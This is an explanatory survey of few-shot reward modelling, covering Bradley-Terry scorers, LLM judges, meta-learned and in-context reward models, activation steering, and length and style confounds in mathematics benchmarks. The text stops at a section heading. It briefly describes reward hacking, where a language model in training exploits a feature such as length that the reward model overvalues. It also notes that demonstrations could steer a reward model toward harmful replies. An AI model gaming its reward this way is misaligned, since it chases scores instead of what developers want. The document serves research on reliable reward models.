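# Few-shot preference learning and tasks judged by correctness

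## Reward models, criteria and the question of correctness

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs, usually text from a language model, or picks the better of two. Developers use it to train the system or to select among its answers. In training, the language model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In selection, the language model writes several replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The criterion is the standard by which one output counts as better than another, such as safety or mathematical correctness.

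Some learning systems need no reward model because their task already defines the reward. In Go, for example, the rules determine who has won. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a game in which the state is the text so far and each move appends a token (a word or a piece of one). Only the reward is unknown. No rule determines whether a summary is good or a reply harmless, so developers have to construct the reward from data, most often from people's comparisons of outputs. Mathematics and code are partial exceptions, since a program can sometimes check the final answer. Sun and van der Schaar add that even there, nobody has an oracle for correctness.

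A constructed reward can be wrong, and training amplifies the mistake because, over thousands of updates, the language model moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even if the developer did not want it.

### Trained scorers and LLM judges

The commonest reward model is a trained scorer. Its builders take a language model and attach a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which somebody has marked one response as better. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that

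P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the model predicts that a judge will prefer A 73% of the time, because the difference is 1 and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction the same. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over the pairs. The penalty for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

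The labels determine the criterion, not this formula. If the labellers always mark the politer reply as better, the model learns to score politeness. A developer who wants it to score correctness can use the same loss with pairs of right and wrong solutions. The formula is a little awkward for correctness, though. For matters of taste, a probability of 73% may reflect real disagreement among people. But a sound proof is always more correct than a flawed one, so here the probability can only reflect the scorer's uncertainty, and full certainty would require an infinite difference in scores.

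The other usual form is the LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to evaluate outputs without training it for that purpose. The instructions in a well-known prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, are to judge two answers impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard their length and order, and finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. To get a score instead, a developer can ask the model whether a single response meets the criterion and use the probability it assigns to the word "Yes".

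Generative reward models have since combined the two forms. They are language models that developers train as evaluators, and they write a critique before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with the Bradley-Terry scorer, which reduces everything about a response to one number. Writing a critique gives the model room to reason about the particular case, but the verdict may not depend on that reasoning.

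### Why a handful of examples

A judge's criterion, or a longer list of criteria called a rubric, is written in its prompt, where anyone can change it. A trained reward model r(x, y) takes only a prompt x and a response y, so its criterion exists only in its weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) calls such models "static once trained". Changing the criterion requires new labels and another training run.

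Labels are the most expensive part of building a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models built from 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model designed as a general base for later adaptation. It needed 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries to perform about as well as one trained on 92,000, but even 3,000 is far more than one person will label in an afternoon.

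Few-shot methods aim to use far fewer examples. A demonstration is a labelled example given to the reward model, either a prompt with a better and a worse response or a single response marked pass or fail. A few-shot reward model is adapted to a new criterion with roughly one to 130 demonstrations. Hong and colleagues test between one and 32, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses up to 130. The score becomes r(x, y, C), where C is the set of demonstrations. Replacing C with demonstrations of another criterion should make the same reward model follow that criterion.

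People want reward models that can adapt from a few examples for at least two reasons. The first is that users differ. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the reward model receives some comparisons made by one type of person and has to predict how the same type would choose between two new responses. The second is that defects turn up late. A language model in training may exploit a feature that the reward model overvalues, such as length, which is known as reward hacking. A team that discovers the exploit would rather write a few dozen corrective examples than collect another hundred thousand labels.

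### Two solutions to one problem

Take a problem from school algebra: find every real number x for which √(x + 6) = x.

The short solution takes two lines. A square root is never negative, so x cannot be negative either. Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0, which has the roots 3 and −2, so x = 3, which is correct.

The long solution fills a page. Its writer restates the problem, works through numbered steps under headings and notes that x must be at least −6 for the root to exist. The writer then squares both sides, says the new equation is equivalent to the old one, factorises it as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, multiplies the factors out again as a check, confirms that both roots are at least −6, and boxes the answer "x = 3 or x = −2". The claim that the equations are equivalent is false, although every later line follows correctly from it. Squaring can add solutions, and here it added x = −2, where the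 left side of the original equation is √4 = 2 and the right side is −2.

In a different kind of pair, a customer asks how to return some shoes. Both replies give the same accurate instructions, but one adds that only an idiot would have thrown away the receipt. A reader can see what is wrong with that reply from its wording alone, without knowing anything about returns. The fault in the long solution is harder to see because the wording is its strongest part.

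Judges are misled by pairs like the two solutions. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones. In one part of it, the language model GPT-4o-mini had lengthened the wrong answers while keeping their errors. Over 920 such pairs, GPT-4o preferred the correct answer 3.9% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model prompted as a judge without demonstrations, did so 1.4% of the time. Chance is 50%. When the wrong answers had tidier formatting instead of extra length, GPT-4o preferred the correct answer 48% of the time. Both judges are old models, and the exact figures will have dated. But an inability to identify correct answers would, on its own, give a score near 50%, so the much lower scores on the lengthened pairs show that the judges were favoring longer answers.

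### Criterion and checking ability

Judging the two solutions well requires knowing the criterion, which is that correctness counts and length and layout do not. It also requires checking ability, the capacity to apply a known criterion to a new case, which for this problem means noticing that −2 fails. Checking ability is hardly an issue for the rude reply, because any current language model can recognise an insult. But such a model may not know that this developer minds insults. A developer writing dialogue for a comic villain might not mind them.

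Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. They divide an evaluation into choosing the criteria, comparing the responses under each one, and combining the results, and they warn that "a meaningful criterion does not guarantee a reliable judgment under that criterion". In one experiment, they trained a generative reward model to list criteria, give a verdict under each, and then name the better response. Rewarding only the final choice raised the accuracy of that choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of the verdicts under individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Another language model derived the reference verdicts from people's written feedback, so any errors it made affect the second pair of figures. A reward model can likewise prefer a correct solution because it is short, and it will then choose wrongly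 when the short solution is incorrect.

The same paper reports how several judges did on RM-Bench, a benchmark that penalises reward models for being swayed by style. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on safety and 67.5% on mathematics, while Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 83.0% and 67.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were much closer together, at 64.4% and 62.6%. Although "correct" is a clear criterion, the scores alone don't show whether the gap between safety and mathematics comes purely from a lack of checking ability. A judge may fail on a long solution because it cannot find the false step, or because it judges by appearance and never looks for one. Demonstrations are more likely to fix the second fault than the first.

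There is firmer evidence that a judge's ability is part of the problem. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that a language model's ability to answer a question is strongly connected to its ability to grade other answers to it. A judge may agree well with human graders on average and still do badly on questions it could not have answered. Their remedy is to give the judge a reference, which is a correct answer to the same problem written by a person. With good references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders better than GPT-4o did with model-written references. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a related finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. The criterion is still correctness, but a reference makes it easier to check, because the judge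 can compare an answer with the reference instead of working out for itself whether the answer is right.

The ability to check correctness also seems to depend heavily on the base model. Chen and colleagues list two versions of RM-R1, a generative reward model, each with about seven billion parameters. The version built on a general-purpose Qwen model scored 67.0% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, and the one built on a DeepSeek reasoning model scored 83.9%. On safety, the Qwen version scored higher, 92.6% against 85.3%. The two base models may differ in several ways, so the comparison only suggests that weakness at checking mathematics need not be permanent.

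Unlike a reference answer, a demonstration concerns a different problem from the one being judged. Suppose a developer shows a reward model eight pairs of solutions to problems in geometry, counting and so on, with the correct solution in each pair marked as better. If the pairs are well chosen, with the correct solution sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, they indicate that the criterion is correctness rather than length. The reward model must then judge the pair about √(x + 6) = x. Unless one of the eight pairs happened to involve a root added by squaring, they don't help it find the false step, and it has to rely on whatever ability it already had.

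An experiment on safety by Hong and colleagues shows fairly clearly that demonstrations can convey a criterion. They gave the same reward model demonstrations with either the usual labels or flipped ones, which mark the harmful response as better. After 32 demonstrations with the usual labels, the model agreed with those labels on 89.4% of new pairs. After 32 with flipped labels, it agreed with the flipped labels on 88.4%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer, which takes no demonstrations, agreed with the flipped labels on only 12.8%. This suggests that the reward model could already tell a harmful reply from a safe one, and that the demonstrations determined which to prefer. Flipping a preference in this way requires no new skill at checking.

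Researchers disagree about whether a few examples can also teach a reward model to judge correctness. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports its most consistent gains on safety and suggests that mathematics is too varied for a few examples to capture. Hong and colleagues claim that eight demonstrations, each contrasting an accurate chain of reasoning with an inaccurate one, gave them a reward model that could train a small language model in mathematics about as well as a program that checked the model's answers against known ones. These claims conflict less if the underlying model could already check much of the mathematics and the examples only drew out that ability, but then it is unclear how much the examples contributed. The question is whether a few examples can make a reward model prefer correct work, including work on problems unlike the examples, and what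 else could do so if they cannot.

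## How a reward model is adapted with a handful of examples

A few-shot reward model computes a score r(x, y, C), where C is the set of demonstrations. Its builders can use C to update the model's weights, rewrite a reward that exists as program code, fill out a prompt, or change the network's internal activations while it processes a response. Researchers have tried all four since 2022. Most of the methods depend on long, expensive earlier training on data from other tasks or other people, so the model has little left to learn for a new criterion.

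### Pre-training on earlier tasks

Robotics researchers faced the problem early. A robot arm learning to open a door can be rewarded only when the door is open, but this gives it very little to learn from. A denser reward that also counts the door's angle and the distance to the handle gives more guidance, but also more ways to score well without opening the door. Learning the reward from people's comparisons removes the need to write one, but PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns every reward from scratch, needed up to 50,000 comparisons on some tasks.

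Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reasoned that comparisons from tasks with windows and drawers should help with tasks involving doors. A labeller compares two short clips of robot behaviour. The reward model scores every moment of each clip, and the scores are added up. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the difference between the two totals into the probability that the labeller prefers one clip to the other, as it does for two texts.

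They pre-trained the reward model with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), an algorithm that looks for weights from which a little further training will fit any task in a family. Let θ be the weights, D_i the comparisons for task i, and L the preference loss. One adaptation step on task i gives

θ_i = θ − α ∇L(θ, D_i),

where α is the size of the step. MAML then adjusts θ to reduce the loss that remains after this step, summed over all the tasks:

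θ ← θ − η ∇ Σ_i L(θ_i, D_i).

With MAML, θ only has to be a good starting point for learning each task's reward. Ordinary training on the pooled comparisons would instead try to fit one reward to every task, which is impossible if one task is to open a window and another is to close it. When a new task arrives, a person answers some comparisons, and a few ordinary gradient steps fit the reward model to the answers. Each time more answers came in, Hejna and Sadigh reset the weights to θ and fitted the model to all the answers again. Continuing to train from the current weights gave worse results.

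After pre-training on ten simulated tasks, the method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new ones, with a twentieth of PEBBLE's 50,000 comparisons. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that few. But the method still needed 2,500 comparisons, and in these tests a program answered them by consulting the task's true reward. Hejna and Sadigh also ran trials with people, and they consider about a hundred answers a reasonable number to ask of a person. The software chose pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. These clips often looked identical to people, so the labellers needed a button to skip them.

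The method also worked on a physical robot arm. In one block-pushing test, the block ended 5.6 cm from its goal on average, compared with 17.3 cm with PEBBLE. In another, the distances were 18.8 cm and 28.0 cm.

Pre-training on earlier tasks can hurt as well as help. In the human trials, PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door by slamming the arm into it. The pre-trained reward favored grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh suspect this limited their own method. They expect training from scratch to work better than adapting when a new task is very unlike the earlier ones.

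### Rewriting the reward as code

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses what a language model has already learned about doors and robots in place of pre-training on earlier tasks. In its method, In-Context Preference Learning, the reward is a short program that a language model writes and rewrites, not a trained scorer.

GPT-4 receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes six candidate reward programs. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one agent on each program, and the simulator renders a video of each agent. A person picks the best and the worst video. The next prompt contains the two programs used to train the agents in those videos, the values that the programs' components took during training, and the changes between earlier winners. GPT-4 then writes six new programs. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of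 the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45 comparisons. Choosing the overall winner takes another four, for a total of 49.

In the main experiments, a hidden reward written by the task's designers stood in for the person. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to run, the method scored 12.0. The best of three methods that learn rewards from scratch, including PEBBLE, scored 9.4, even though some of their runs used 15,000 comparisons. With a simulated robotic hand, the gap was wider, 13.2 to 0.3.

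On the hand task, most of that advantage came from GPT-4's existing knowledge. When Yu and colleagues had it write 30 programs with no feedback, the best scored 9.5, and the preferences raised this to 13.2. On the running task, the best program written without feedback scored 9.4, no better than the best method that learns from scratch, so the preferences accounted for the whole advantage there. When real volunteers chose the videos, the gain over no feedback averaged 18.4% across five tasks, but it was about 1% on two of them. These scores are also the best of several runs, which raises the scores of every method.

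Preferences are more obviously needed for a task such as "make a humanoid jump like a real human", for which nobody has a formula. With the early programs, the humanoid lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. With programs written after people had chosen among the videos, it lowered its body and then jumped from both legs. A clear majority of the people who judged the results preferred this jump to the version made without feedback.

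### One person's choices in a prompt

Language models can also read the demonstrations in a prompt, so a change of criterion requires no gradient steps or new code. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to personal taste. Its method, Few-Shot Preference Optimization, treats each user as a separate meta-learning task. The prompt contains a few of the user's choices, such as preferring to take the children to a museum over a bar crawl at the weekend, followed by a new question, for example how to spend five days in Mexico.

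During training, the model sees several choices by one user and has to predict another choice by the same user. By repeating this across many users, it learns to infer a person's taste from a few choices. After training, its weights stay fixed, and only the choices in the prompt change from one person to the next.

The method has no separate scorer, because the language model that writes the replies also supplies the reward. The score of a reply is

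r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the reply, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β is a constant. A reply scores well if training has made it more likely. For each pair, let h be the log ratio for the chosen reply minus the log ratio for the rejected one. The training loss is (h − 1/(2β))². If β is 0.1, for instance, the target for h is 5, and the loss penalises a gap of 8 as much as a gap of 2. The usual Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the two scores apart.

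In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user, such as "family-oriented and loves to travel", and then uses it when answering. A set of N two-way choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, or 256 for eight choices and 65,536 for sixteen. This is plenty if tastes fall into fairly broad types.

Real people's choices are slow to collect, so Singh and colleagues had language models play the users and generated more than a million preferences. The first descriptions of these users were too vague. A man's age, home state and love of travel don't show whether he would prefer a steakhouse or a vegan restaurant, so the model that labelled the pairs was close to guessing. The entropy of its labels, which measures their unpredictability, was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin. The team had GPT-4o add details to each description until it was specific enough to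 determine the user's choices, and the entropy fell to 0.13.

The trained model was a version of Llama with three billion parameters. On questions from 1,500 invented users, an automatic judge preferred its replies to those of the original Llama 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when the trained model first wrote a description of the user. Giving the original Llama the true description raised its win rate to 90.9% over its replies without one. For these users, a description inferred from a few choices was about as useful as the real one. But real people are less consistent than the invented users, who were designed to be consistent.

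In a trial, 50 real participants preferred the personalised replies to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate preferred replies 72% of the time. It is unclear how much of this preference came from personalisation, because the trial did not include a version trained with the same loss but apparently without the user's choices. On the invented users, that version won 72.4% of comparisons against the original model. The trial's questions covered harmless topics such as hobbies and travel, and values and politics were deliberately left out.

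Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, are more doubtful about personal reward models. They tested using the reward model to steer one shared language model as it writes, because a company cannot afford to train a separate language model for every user. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of log π + λr, where π is the token's probability under the language model, r is the personal reward, and λ sets the weight of that reward.

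A reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs was a poor guide to how well it steered a language model. On preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, one method ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly alone and about 81% when combined with the language model. Another ranked 77.8% correctly alone but only 53% when combined. Across methods, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order. On PRISM, a dataset of varied preferences from real people, a single reward model trained on everyone's choices scored 77.9%, while the personalised ones scored between 52.8% and 74.3%.

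Rezk and colleagues did not test Few-Shot Preference Optimization, so these results do not count directly against it. In fact, they found that for language models of three billion parameters or more, putting examples of the user's choices in the prompt worked better than any of the reward models. In that test, the models wrote titles for research abstracts and were scored on how much their titles overlapped with the authors' own. But the results suggest caution about every accuracy figure in this section that comes from ranking ready-made pairs, because a reward model that ranks such pairs well may still be a bad guide for a model writing something new.

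### Training a scorer to read demonstrations

Variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), the few-shot reward model from Hong and colleagues that followed flipped safety labels, also takes its demonstrations in the prompt. Unlike the personalisation method, it keeps a separate scorer, and it also estimates how certain its scores are.

The prompt lists the demonstrations, each with a question, a chosen reply and a rejected reply, followed by the new question and one reply to score. It contains no instructions. For the customer who wants to return some shoes, a developer would include a few pairs in which the chosen reply is polite and the rejected one is insulting. The model would have to infer from these pairs what the developer objects to.

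Where an ordinary scorer produces one number, this one produces two: a utility u, which plays the part of the usual score, and an evidence score s. To compare a preferred reply w with a rejected reply l, the model scores each in a separate pass and combines the results:

μ = σ(u_w − u_l)

τ = Softplus(s_w) + Softplus(s_l) + 1, where Softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s).

The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula, so μ is the predicted probability of preferring w. The second line gives a concentration τ, which is always greater than 1. Together, μ and τ define a distribution over the true probability of preferring w, Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), which has mean μ and becomes narrower as τ grows.

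Suppose the utilities differ by 1 and both evidence scores are 0. Then μ = σ(1) = 0.73. Softplus(0) is log 2, or 0.693, so τ = 0.693 + 0.693 + 1 = 2.39. The distribution is Beta(1.74, 0.64), with a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.24, which is very wide for a quantity between 0 and 1. If both evidence scores were 10, τ would be 21 and the standard deviation would be 0.09, but the mean would still be 0.73. An ordinary scorer would output 0.73 in both cases.

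The training loss for a pair with N demonstrations is

L = −(ψ(μτ) − ψ(τ)) + (λ/N) · KL( Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1) ).

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first part is the average of −log z when z follows the Beta distribution, and it falls as the distribution moves towards 1, which represents certainty in the right choice. The second part is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Beta(1, 1) is flat and represents having no information about the pair, so this part penalises confidence. Dividing by N weakens the penalty as the number of demonstrations grows. In the worked case, the first part is 0.40 and the divergence is 0.39. With λ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for their main results, the loss is 0.44 with one demonstration and 0.40 with sixteen.

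Hong and colleagues prove that, because of the penalty, their loss has its minimum at a finite τ and at a μ strictly between 0 and 1, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss. They present this as protection against over-optimisation. It limits how confident the reward model becomes about its training pairs, but a language model could still find bad replies that score highly.

For reinforcement learning, each reply needs a single number, and Hong and colleagues use R = Softplus(s) × u. The training loss depends only on differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every u would leave the loss unchanged but could change which reply has the higher R. For example, a reply with u = 1 and s = 0 has a reward of 0.69, and one with u = 0 and s = 1 has a reward of 0. After adding 10 to both utilities, the rewards are 7.6 and 13.1, which reverses the order. The loss does not prevent this, though the trained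 model may well keep its utilities near zero in practice.

Hong and colleagues trained the model on about 65,000 examples from a public collection of preference datasets, with up to 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They drew the demonstrations from the training data, assuming that each dataset in the collection follows a consistent standard. Only the adaptation to a new criterion is few-shot. The table gives the model's accuracy on new pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. "Reversed" means that the labels were flipped in both the demonstrations and the test.

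| Demonstrations | SafeRLHF, standard | SafeRLHF, reversed | HHH, standard | HHH, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 62.7% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 79.9% | 75.1% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 86.9% | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 16 | 89.0% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| 32 | 89.4% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer | 87.2% | 12.8% | 86.4% | 13.6% |

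The standard and reversed tests use the same pairs, so if a model ignores its demonstrations, its accuracies on the two tests must add up to 100%, as they do for the ordinary scorer. On SafeRLHF, the few-shot model's two accuracies add up to 124% after one demonstration and 174% after four, so most of the adaptation on safety happens within the first four. The model needs more demonstrations to adapt to the broader HHH criteria, and its accuracy on them is still rising slightly at 32.

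The demonstrations provide flexibility, but with standard labels, the best fixed reward model in the comparison did slightly better than the few-shot model with 32 demonstrations, scoring 89.8% to 89.4% on SafeRLHF and 91.8% to 88.9% on HHH-Alignment. On ordinary chat in RM-Bench, the few-shot model's accuracy rose from 48.2% with one demonstration to 69.8% with 32, about level with the best fixed model. Its accuracy on mathematics and code changed much less.

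A developer can also mix demonstrations of different criteria. RM-Bench includes harmless prompts that a model should answer and harmful prompts that it should refuse. Hong and colleagues varied the share of demonstrations from each set. In the version built on a small Llama model, accuracy ranged from about 20% to 100% on the prompts to answer and from about 75% to 100% on the prompts to refuse, with one rising as the other fell. A fixed reward model gives a single compromise between the two. Anyone who controls the demonstrations can also steer the reward model towards harmful replies, so Hong and colleagues recommend restricting access to the demonstrations.

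### Changing the activations

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* describes a method that needs no preliminary training and leaves the demonstrations out of the final prompt. The method uses a language model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Each layer of the model has many heads, and each head outputs a list of numbers, called its activation, at every token.

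The developer first turns each labelled example into a question that asks either whether a response to a prompt meets the criterion or which of two responses is better. As the model reads each question, the software records every attention head's activation at the last token. It then averages each head's activations over the examples. The averages should keep what the examples have in common, which is the criterion, and weaken what is specific to each.

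The software then chooses which heads to alter. It gives every head a probability of selection, draws a set of heads at random, replaces their outputs with their averages, and checks how well the model now judges some labelled examples. Over 600 steps, REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, raises the probabilities of heads that appeared in successful sets and lowers the others. To score a new response, the software replaces the chosen heads' outputs with their averages, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and takes the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response meets the criterion.

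The inserted averages are the same for every new response, so they cannot carry information about any particular one. The rest of the network has to distinguish good responses from bad ones. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4o.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, 130 examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 75.9% to 78.0% on safety and from 88.2% to 94.7% on chat, but accuracy on harder chat questions fell slightly, from 58.6% to 57.1%. The gains were larger on safety questions that involve images, where the same model rose from 79.6% to 98.2% and another open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 4.9% to 81.6%. The paper reports that performance improves with more examples, but the trend is weak on text safety, where accuracy was 74.3% with 12 examples, 77.1% with 20 and 75.6% with 40. LoRA, a standard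 technique that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, reached 77.5% with 130 examples, nearly the same as the new method.

The most striking results are on PreferenceHack, the benchmark of pairs in which the worse answer has a tempting surface feature. The method used 80 examples of each kind of pair. The figures show how often it preferred the better answer in 920 new pairs.

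| Method | Qwen: length | Qwen: format | Qwen: positivity | LLaVA: length | LLaVA: format | LLaVA: positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no demonstrations | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% | 14.5% | 44.9% | 59.2% |
| LLM judge, 8 demonstrations in the prompt | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% | 23.2% | 37.5% | 57.2% |
| Probability of "Yes", no demonstrations | 17.7% | 50.7% | 93.6% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 77.0% |
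| Activation Reward Model, 80 examples | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 79.9% | 90.1% |

On Qwen, the method turned an almost total preference for longer answers into a fairly strong preference for better ones. Putting eight demonstrations in the prompt was much less effective. The method did not succeed with length on LLaVA, where most of the improvement came from using the probability of "Yes" instead of a verdict. The activations added less than four points, and the model remained at chance. On format, the method helped both models substantially.

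The paper's main text and appendix describe the length pairs differently. In the main text, GPT-4o-mini lengthened wrong answers while keeping their errors. In the appendix, the better answer is a short human-written summary of a Reddit post, and the worse one is a summary by GPT-4o-mini, which was told to be verbose and repetitive without adding new facts. If the appendix is right, the long summary may contain no factual errors, and the unaided judges' low scores reflect a preference for long summaries more than a failure to detect errors.

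On either account, the longer answer is the worse one in all 80 examples and all 920 test pairs, so a reward model that had learned only to pick the shorter answer would do very well on the test. Such a model may be all a developer needs to stop a language model from padding its replies, but it would also score a short wrong solution to √(x + 6) = x above a long correct one.

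## Results on mathematics and code

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* attributes its few-shot reward model's gains on safety to a property it calls "taskness". The paper argues that safety is a well-defined task, so a few safe and unsafe replies show clearly what the developer wants. A few examples from mathematics would show much less, because the subject includes geometry, number theory, complex analysis and many other fields. The paper therefore expects the method to weaken on tasks whose criteria are too broad for a few examples, "such as mathematics", and suggests that the same may be true of few-shot reward models in general.

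"Well-defined" is perhaps the wrong word, since correctness is a clear criterion and only the work of checking it varies by field. But either reading of the claim implies that examples should help more with safety than with mathematics.

### Gains on safety and on reasoning

The paper's main results allow a rough test of this prediction. The table shows the accuracy of two models, each with about seven billion parameters, first as LLM judges without demonstrations and then with activations taken from up to 130 examples. The text rows come from RewardBench, whose reasoning part mixes mathematics and code. The image rows come from Multimodal RewardBench, a similar test with pictures in the questions.

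| Test | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, with examples | LLaVA, no examples | LLaVA, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: safety | 75.9% | 78.0% | 68.9% | 71.0% |
| Text: reasoning | 70.6% | 78.9% | 52.8% | 69.0% |
| Images: safety | 79.6% | 98.2% | 4.9% | 81.6% |
| Images: mathematics | 57.0% | 59.6% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| Images: code | 57.3% | 60.2% | 57.9% | 50.6% |

The results on text go against the claim, since both models gained only about two points on safety, while on reasoning Qwen gained eight and LLaVA sixteen. The results on images support it, since safety improved greatly, results on mathematics hardly changed, and LLaVA's accuracy on code fell to chance.

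Another possible explanation for the image results is that the questions were too hard for models of this size. Both models started close to 50% on mathematics, so there may have been little ability for the examples to draw out. But LLaVA also started close to 50% on text reasoning and improved a great deal, so a poor start does not rule out a gain. The activation method was also not always the best way to use examples, since putting eight demonstrations in LLaVA's prompt raised its accuracy on image mathematics to 58.1%, five points higher than with the activation method.

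LLaVA's large gain on image safety should be interpreted with care. A judge that is wrong 95% of the time either can tell the two answers apart but prefers the wrong one, or is failing to give a usable verdict. The examples only had to reverse its preference in the first case, or get it to answer in the second. Neither kind of gain would be possible on mathematics for a judge that cannot tell which solution is right.

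The number of examples made surprisingly little difference to reasoning. Qwen reached 78.2% with 12 examples, 78.4% with 20, 77.1% with 40, 79.3% with 80 and 78.9% with 130, so almost all of the gain came from the first 12. Twelve examples cannot cover geometry, number theory and programming, so Qwen must have learned something that the pairs have in common. This could be the criterion itself, if the examples made Qwen attend to correctness and it could already check much of the work, or it could be a feature of the pairs unrelated to correctness.

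### Short correct solutions in RewardBench

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. According to *AceMath* (2024), people's solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than a model's. The correct solution therefore usually has fewer steps, and a reward model can do well by choosing the solution that looks less like GPT-4's writing. *AceMath* suggests that this partly explains why the best reward models score above 95% on these pairs.

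This matters for the activation method because unadapted Qwen prefers longer responses, as its results on PreferenceHack showed. If that preference lowered its score on RewardBench's mathematics, a dozen examples with short correct solutions could have raised the score again without making the model any better at checking solutions.

Length may not account for the whole gain. The difference in style concerns the mathematics pairs, but the paper gives a single figure for mathematics and code together, so readers cannot tell where the gain occurred. LoRA reached only 72.4% on reasoning with the same number of examples. If the shortcut were very easy to learn, one might expect LoRA to have learned it too, although 130 examples may have been too few for LoRA to do so. The confound is plausible, but the published figures cannot confirm it or rule it out.

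In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built RewardMATH, a benchmark that avoids the problem. They had GPT-4 rewrite the correct solutions so that these, like the wrong ones, read like a model's work. They set each correct solution against nine wrong ones from various models, arguing that a single wrong solution is too small a sample to show whether a reward model is robust. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct solution highest of the ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

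*AceMath* reports that most reward models score only about 30% or less on RewardMATH. Part of the drop from 95% occurs because the correct solution must beat all nine wrong ones. A reward model that won each comparison 95% of the time, independently of the others, would beat all nine 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time. In practice, all nine comparisons depend on the same correct solution's score, so wins tend to occur together, which raises the expected figure above 63%. The number of wrong solutions alone therefore cannot explain a score of 30%, and the reward models must also be worse at the individual comparisons.

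Kim and colleagues also found that a reward model's score on RewardMATH correlates strongly with how well it works for improving a language model's answers, while its score on the older RewardBench hardly does. A good RewardBench score in mathematics is thus weak evidence that a reward model is useful for mathematics. The problem also extends beyond mathematics. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of reward models in ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing, and the accuracy of some leading models fell well below chance. Wu and colleagues suspect that recent progress on standard benchmarks is partly overfitting.

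Testing a few-shot method on RewardMATH would show whether a dozen examples teach it to prefer correct solutions or short ones. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* does not include this test, but the in-context reward model from Hong and colleagues has been tested on a benchmark with a similar aim.

### Thirty-two demonstrations on RM-Bench

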